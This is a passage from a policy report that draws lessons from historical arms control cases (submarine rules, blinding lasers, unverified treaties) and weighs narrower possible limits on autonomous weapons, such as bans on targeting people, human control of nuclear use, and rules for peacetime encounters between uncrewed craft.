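Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–1922, but the other naval powers wanted to keep them. The powers tried to regulate submarines instead, agreeing on rules of use in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and renewing them without a time limit in 1936. Mallison and Mallison reproduce the text in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was near.

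A submarine could hardly obey this rule and remain useful. It had no room for a merchant crew, and surfacing to give a warning exposed it to gunfire and ramming. British instructions of 1938 allowed merchant captains to fire first if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking ships without warning, and merchant ships also radioed the positions of submarines to the navy.

Germany wrote the rule against attacking merchant ships without warning into its naval code, and on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered the fleet to follow it. By 17 October, German commanders had orders to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the United States secretly ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. Two decades earlier, an advisory committee to the American delegation at the Washington naval conference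 had predicted that the public would bring down any government that tried this.

After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. According to Mallison and Mallison, who quote the judgment, the judges declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships. They found that his order to sink neutral ships without warning in declared zones had violated the 1936 rules, but they did not base his ten-year sentence on these violations, partly because the United States had waged the same kind of war in the Pacific.

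The Mallisons think even this finding was wrong, since most neutral ships in the Atlantic zones were sailing for the Allies and had become part of their war effort. That reading is generous, because the rule was written to save the lives of crews, whoever they worked for. On either view, it was hard to punish one side for something both sides had done. A court that tried a Russian officer for using autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty if Ukraine had used them in the same way.

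Of the five cases, the submarine rules come closest to a rule that a human must approve every attack. A submarine that surfaced lost its concealment, and a drone that waits for its operator's approval gives the enemy time to jam the link. In both cases the enemy can make obeying riskier, by putting guns and radios on merchant ships or by strengthening its jamming. The submarine rules collapsed even though everyone could see that navies were breaking them. Owners soon noticed when their ships failed to arrive, and survivors could describe the attack.

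However, submarine commanders had no good alternative, while drone pilots can often use terminal guidance or a fibre-optic cable. The September text also doesn't require constant supervision, so the submarine rules are a warning mainly against a stricter treaty that requires a human decision at the moment of every attack.

### Blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can prohibit a weapon in time. In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had offered one for sale earlier that year, and American firms had built prototypes. The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol, and no army is confirmed to have broken it.

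The states that joined the ban on blinding lasers gave up very little. Armies may still use dazzlers, which blind a person only temporarily, and a soldier blinded for a few minutes is almost as helpless as one blinded permanently. Scharre and Lamberth think this narrow scope helped the ban to last. They also credit its focus on a weapon's intended effect, because rules based on technical details soon go out of date when a technology is new.

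The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a weak precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons, because governments were giving up prototypes that no soldiers' lives depended on. A focus on intent would also suit drones badly, because it is harder to tell a drone's purpose from its design than that of a laser built to blind. The September definition avoids this problem by referring to capability, but it may become outdated sooner.

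### Agreements without inspectors

Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University. They sorted the agreements by the strongest form of oversight in each: independent verification, reports by the states themselves, consultation, or none. The largest group, about 50 agreements or nearly 40%, had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the decade after. One of the few verified agreements concluded later, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

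The study came out of a two-day research event. Its figures describe what treaties contain, not whether states obeyed them, and they give a small regional pact the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The claim in one heading that 40% of "all regulated weapons" lack oversight does not follow from a share of agreements, because several agreements can cover the same weapon.

Agreements without inspectors, such as the Geneva Protocol and the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, have often held. Scharre and Lamberth argue that rivals need some way to observe each other, but not necessarily formal inspections. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, had no verification provisions, probably because nobody could build a battleship in secret.

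Biological weapons are a more worrying comparison, which Wan and colleagues also draw. States can develop them in ordinary laboratories, just as they can develop autonomous weapons on civilian computers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them completely but provides no inspectors, and an attempt to add verification failed in 2001. The Soviet Union joined the convention while it was building a huge secret programme, which continued into the 1990s. The CCW's consensus rule makes a similar treaty on autonomous weapons quite likely.

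### Cases that contradict a simple lesson

Five cases cannot determine how much each condition matters. Even if value, membership, checks, penalties and the number of holders could each take only two forms, they could combine in 32 ways, and five cases could cover at most five of those. Governments also tend to write treaties about weapons they are willing to restrict, which makes bans look more effective than they would be against weapons chosen at random. The war in Ukraine creates a bias in the other direction. It has strained the mine and cluster munition treaties at the same time, so their recent troubles are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

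Scharre and Lamberth describe many other attempts at arms control. Each one in the table is evidence against a lesson that readers might draw from the five cases.

| Case | What happened | Lesson it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbows | The pope banned their use against Christians in 1139, but they were common in European armies by the end of the century | A total ban with moral authority behind it is enough |
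| Firearms in Japan | From the early 1600s the government took control of production, and guns almost disappeared from warfare for 250 years | States never give up an effective weapon |
| Battleships | Five naval powers limited their fleets from 1922 to 1936, when Japan let the treaty lapse | Great powers never limit weapons they consider vital |
| Expanding bullets | Armies have mostly obeyed the 1899 ban, although police forces prefer these bullets | Bans work only on ineffective weapons |
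| Intermediate-range missiles | The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed theirs under inspection, but Russia later broke the treaty and it collapsed in 2019 | Inspection is enough |

The first two successes depended on unusual circumstances. Japan's rulers had defeated their domestic rivals and faced no serious foreign threat until American warships arrived in 1853. The naval treaty had only five parties, while a ban on autonomous weapons would need many more, some of which are at war.

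The missile treaty failed partly because only a cruise missile's owner could know with confidence whether it was banned, and a ban on autonomous weapons would share this problem. A former member of the American negotiating team described the difficulty in Just Security in 2014. The treaty prohibited missiles by their range, which for ballistic missiles meant the longest distance flown in a test, and the other side could observe that. Engineers can trust a cruise missile after testing it over half its range, so negotiators defined its range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which the other side could not observe in the same way. When the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, the dispute depended partly on information that Russia would not share.

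The negotiator was concerned about the range of future autonomous weapons, but target selection raises the same problem. A rival could observe every test of permitted terminal guidance and still not know how well the software would choose targets on its own.

The ban on expanding bullets is a more encouraging precedent. These bullets stop an enemy more reliably than ordinary ones, yet most armies have done without them for over a century. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to older taboos against cruel ammunition, but it must also have helped that ordinary bullets work nearly as well. Drones with terminal guidance, which steer themselves to a target after a pilot locks onto it, could be a similar substitute for autonomous drones, unless jamming became too strong for pilots to lock on.

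## Narrower limits that may be easier to enforce

The earlier bans that lasted were mostly simple and left armies with a good substitute. A treaty on autonomous weapons could do both by forbidding only some uses. Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, recommends this approach because rivalry between the great powers is an obstacle to a comprehensive treaty. He would start with the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons. The table shows how seven narrower rules do on three tests.

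| Rule | Can others see a breach? | Cost of complying in war | Would possessor states accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Sometimes, from recovered software | High where infantry attack on foot | Perhaps some; Russia opposes new prohibitions |
| Attacks only on objects that are military by nature | Often, once autonomy is proved | High where armies drive civilian vehicles | Unlikely for now |
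| Numerical limits on area, time and attacks | Partly, from radar tracks and mission files | Low for short-range drones, higher for long-range ones | General wording, but probably not numbers |
| A human decision for any nuclear use | Hardly ever | Very low | Most already say they do |
| Rules for peacetime encounters | Usually | None | Probably |
| No transfers to armed groups | Often, but late | Low, except for states that arm such groups | In principle |
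| National policies | By legislators more than by rivals | Each government sets its own | Some already have them |

### Weapons that target people

In an August 2026 paper, the ICRC proposed a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The Mine Ban Treaty uses the same words and does not cover mines that only a vehicle sets off, so its members have already accepted a similar distinction between people and vehicles.

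The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. It is concerned about civilians and about soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police forces might use the weapons, and that states or armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse them.

A recovered drone could provide evidence of a breach. The software's ability to recognise people proves little by itself, because a careful designer would include it so that the drone could break off an attack when civilians appeared. Investigators could run the software on recorded scenes in a laboratory to see whether it steers towards people or away from them. Since the proposed ban covers development, they would not need to wait for an attack.

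How much an army gives up by complying depends on how the enemy fights. An army facing columns of tanks would give up little. In Ukraine, however, Russian soldiers often attack in small groups, on foot or on motorcycles. Ukrainian forces could still use remotely controlled drones and terminal guidance against them, so they would give up only the attacks that these methods can't carry out because of jamming or a shortage of pilots.

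American policy is already more lenient towards autonomous weapons that attack only objects than towards those that attack people. Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles don't need this approval if they engage only "materiel targets", such as missiles. American officers are therefore familiar with the distinction, though Washington might not accept a ban on the rest.

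### Objects that are military by nature

The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A tank stays a military objective wherever it goes, while other objects can change status quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before a drone hits it.

This rule would make some breaches much easier to prove, because the object that the drone hit is evidence. Ukrainian specialists believe that software chose the propane tanks as the target in the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three people. If it did, a ban on targeting people would not cover the attack, but the restriction to military objects would, and nobody would have to argue about what the commander could foresee.

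But armies would give up a lot by complying in a war where both sides move troops and supplies in ordinary vans and pickup trucks. States removed the restriction from the UN draft before September 2026, which suggests that at least some of them were unwilling to accept it.

### One vehicle under two rules

Suppose an autonomous drone searches a road, finds an armoured carrier with eight soldiers inside and destroys it. A rule against targeting people would allow this, because the drone's target profile describes a vehicle, but a rule against all autonomous targeting would forbid it, because no human chose that carrier.

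| What the drone attacks | Rule against targeting people | The same rule, plus the restriction to military objects | Rule against all autonomous targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured carrier with soldiers inside | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Civilian pickup truck with soldiers inside | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Soldiers who have jumped out of the carrier | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
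| Soldier on a civilian motorcycle | Disputed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Carrier that a pilot has locked onto | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The motorcycle is disputed because the rider makes up much of the shape that the software recognises. A similar problem arises if the software uses passengers' heat to ignore empty trucks. The target profile then partly represents people, even though the drone always hits a vehicle.

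The broader rule, against all autonomous targeting, is easier to apply because investigators would have to prove only that no human chose the target. Under the rule against targeting people, they would also have to prove what the software was looking for. But the broader rule would also prohibit more attacks. If searching drones could find 30 military vehicles, 30 civilian vehicles carrying soldiers, and 40 soldiers on foot in a heavily jammed area, a rule against targeting people would leave the 60 vehicles open to autonomous attack. Adding the restriction to military objects would leave only the 30 military vehicles, and a rule against all autonomous targeting would leave none.

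The narrower rule also does little for the soldiers in the carrier, who die even though no human chose to attack them. It addresses the worry about mistaken identity better than the objection that a machine should not decide to kill.

### Limits on area, time and attacks

The September 2026 text already mentions limits on area and duration but sets no numbers. Numbers would matter because the risk to civilians grows as a weapon searches a larger area or for longer. Suppose one civilian truck enters each square kilometre every hour, and the software mistakes 1% of such trucks for military ones. A drone that searches four square kilometres for half an hour would encounter two civilian trucks and have a 2% chance of making at least one mistake. If it searched 25 square kilometres for two hours, it would encounter 50, and the chance would be about 39%.

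Most FPV drones can fly for well under an hour on a battery, so a 30-minute limit on searching would barely restrict them. It would restrict long-range drones and loitering munitions much more. A limit of one attack per drone would also barely restrict FPV drones, because the attack usually destroys them. An army could still launch a thousand. To have any effect, the limit would have to apply to all the attacks that follow from one commander's order.

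Violations of a time limit are easier to detect because the defender can gather some of the evidence. If the limit were ten minutes and radar tracked a drone circling over a city for forty, the defender would have a record without the attacker's help. The attacker could claim that the drone was only waiting to strike a preset target, so investigators would still need wreckage or a mission file.

Possessor states might accept general limits, since many armies plan attacks within such limits. They would probably resist fixed numbers, which may not suit the next generation of drones. As a compromise, each state could declare its own numerical limits and update them every year. Even if those limits were generous, investigators could compare them with a recovered mission file.

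### A human decision for nuclear use

Nuclear-armed states would give up very little by accepting a rule that only people may decide to use a nuclear weapon. A missile from another continent takes around half an hour to arrive, which leaves leaders a short time to decide, and submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack. The rule could also prevent mistaken launches. If a warning system produced one convincing false alarm every ten years, an automatic system would launch at the first. If officers had a 99% chance of rejecting each false alarm, the chance of a mistaken launch over 50 years would be about 5%.

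The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that it should be. Russia did not join either statement. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) lists a draft resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems.

A US Senate committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the bill would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, whereas a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. This omission matters because a president who relies on a computer's warning and chooses from its list of targets may have little basis for disagreeing with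 the computer. Stanislav Petrov could reject the Soviet warning in 1983 partly because he distrusted the system that produced it.

Violations of a rule against letting computers launch nuclear weapons would be hard to detect, because no nuclear power would let a rival inspect its launch software. The first clear sign of a breach could be a launch. The rule therefore depends on self-interest, which is unusually strong here because no government wants its own computer to start a nuclear war.

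### Encounters between uncrewed craft

Uncrewed boats and aircraft from rival countries already meet in peacetime. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. Future craft may be armed and make more decisions themselves. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

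The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 offers a model for narrower limits. American and Soviet warships had been harassing and sometimes colliding with each other, so the two governments agreed to keep clear, signal their intentions and stop aiming weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks. Their naval officers then met every year to discuss complaints. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft in *AI and International Stability* (2021).

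Such an agreement could require uncrewed craft to broadcast a standard signal, keep a minimum distance and never fire first outside a war. Distance gives people time to intervene. Two boats approaching each other at 40 knots each would close a two-kilometre gap in about 49 seconds, while a five-kilometre gap would give their operators about two minutes to call each other.

Both sides could record most encounters at sea or in the air, so a breach would usually be visible, although underwater drones are harder to track and often cannot transmit. States that already have autonomous weapons would keep all of them and lower the risk of an accidental war. This is therefore probably the easiest of the narrower rules to agree on, but it would do nothing to protect soldiers or civilians once a war had begun.

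### Transfers to armed groups

Governments that disagree about their own weapons may still agree that armed groups should not have them. The General Assembly's 2025 draft resolution on autonomous weapons listed their spread to "non-State actors" as a concern. In 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted the binding Resolution 1540, which forbids states to help such groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on autonomous weapons would bind every UN member without a new treaty.

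Investigators can often trace a captured drone to its maker, but that may not lead to a penalty. In January 2018 a UN panel reported that Iran had broken the arms embargo on Yemen's Houthis by failing to prevent the supply of missiles and drones. The next month Russia vetoed a resolution that would have expressed concern about Iran's role.

Most states that already have these weapons would give up little by accepting the rule, though those that use armed groups as allies would give up a lot. The rule would work best for finished weapons, tested targeting software and combat footage, and would hardly work at all for ordinary computers.

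### National policies

A government can also restrict its own forces without waiting for a treaty. The American directive is the best-known example, but its future is uncertain. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public one.

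According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January Pentagon memo on AI apparently removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The June order does not restore the phrase, but calls for AI that is "controllable" and respects the chain of command. Whatever the memo's legal effect, a defence secretary can weaken a national policy without any other country's consent.

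Congress could make the policy harder to change. The Senate committee's draft would write the human-judgment requirement into law, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft does not explain what such judgment involves. The draft is more specific about practical duties. Operators would need a way to stop the weapon, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target and maintain a database of failures and near misses. The House version is vaguer and leaves more to the Pentagon. The bill had not become law by early December.

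These measures would help American legislators more than foreign governments. The directive allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees about waivers, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, but Russia and China would not necessarily learn of them.

American allies use equally flexible terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Allies could compare these policies in a joint exercise, but the terms are too flexible for a rival to show that a particular attack broke a rule.

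National policies are easy to accept because they leave governments free to expand their forces. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Whether partial limits legitimise the rest

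Campaigners fear that a rule against some autonomous weapons will make the others seem acceptable. The American directive gives them some evidence. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the 2023 revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because it showed them how to get a weapon approved. The Senate draft also combines its safeguards with an instruction to "maximize uses" of the technology. A partial treaty could also remove the public pressure for a stronger one. After the 1963 treaty banned all nuclear tests except those underground, the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests than they had before.

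Supporters of partial limits reply that these limits build the habits and institutions a stronger treaty would need. An army that already records why its software chose each target could later give those records to inspectors. Officers who meet every year to discuss encounters at sea know whom to call in a crisis. Scharre and Lamberth add that an agreement can reduce harm even if some parties violate it, and that small steps now could make later ones easier.

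The objection is most serious for the restriction to military objects, because a list of permitted targets can look like approval to attack them without human control. It is much weaker against the rules on nuclear decisions and peacetime encounters, which don't describe any autonomous attack as acceptable. Negotiators could reduce the danger by stating that the treaty does not authorise anything it fails to prohibit, and by setting a date to reconsider the weapons it leaves out. Even so, a narrow treaty might make a wider ban harder to agree, because armies that spend ten years organising their forces around permitted autonomous weapons will have more to lose from such a ban than they do today.
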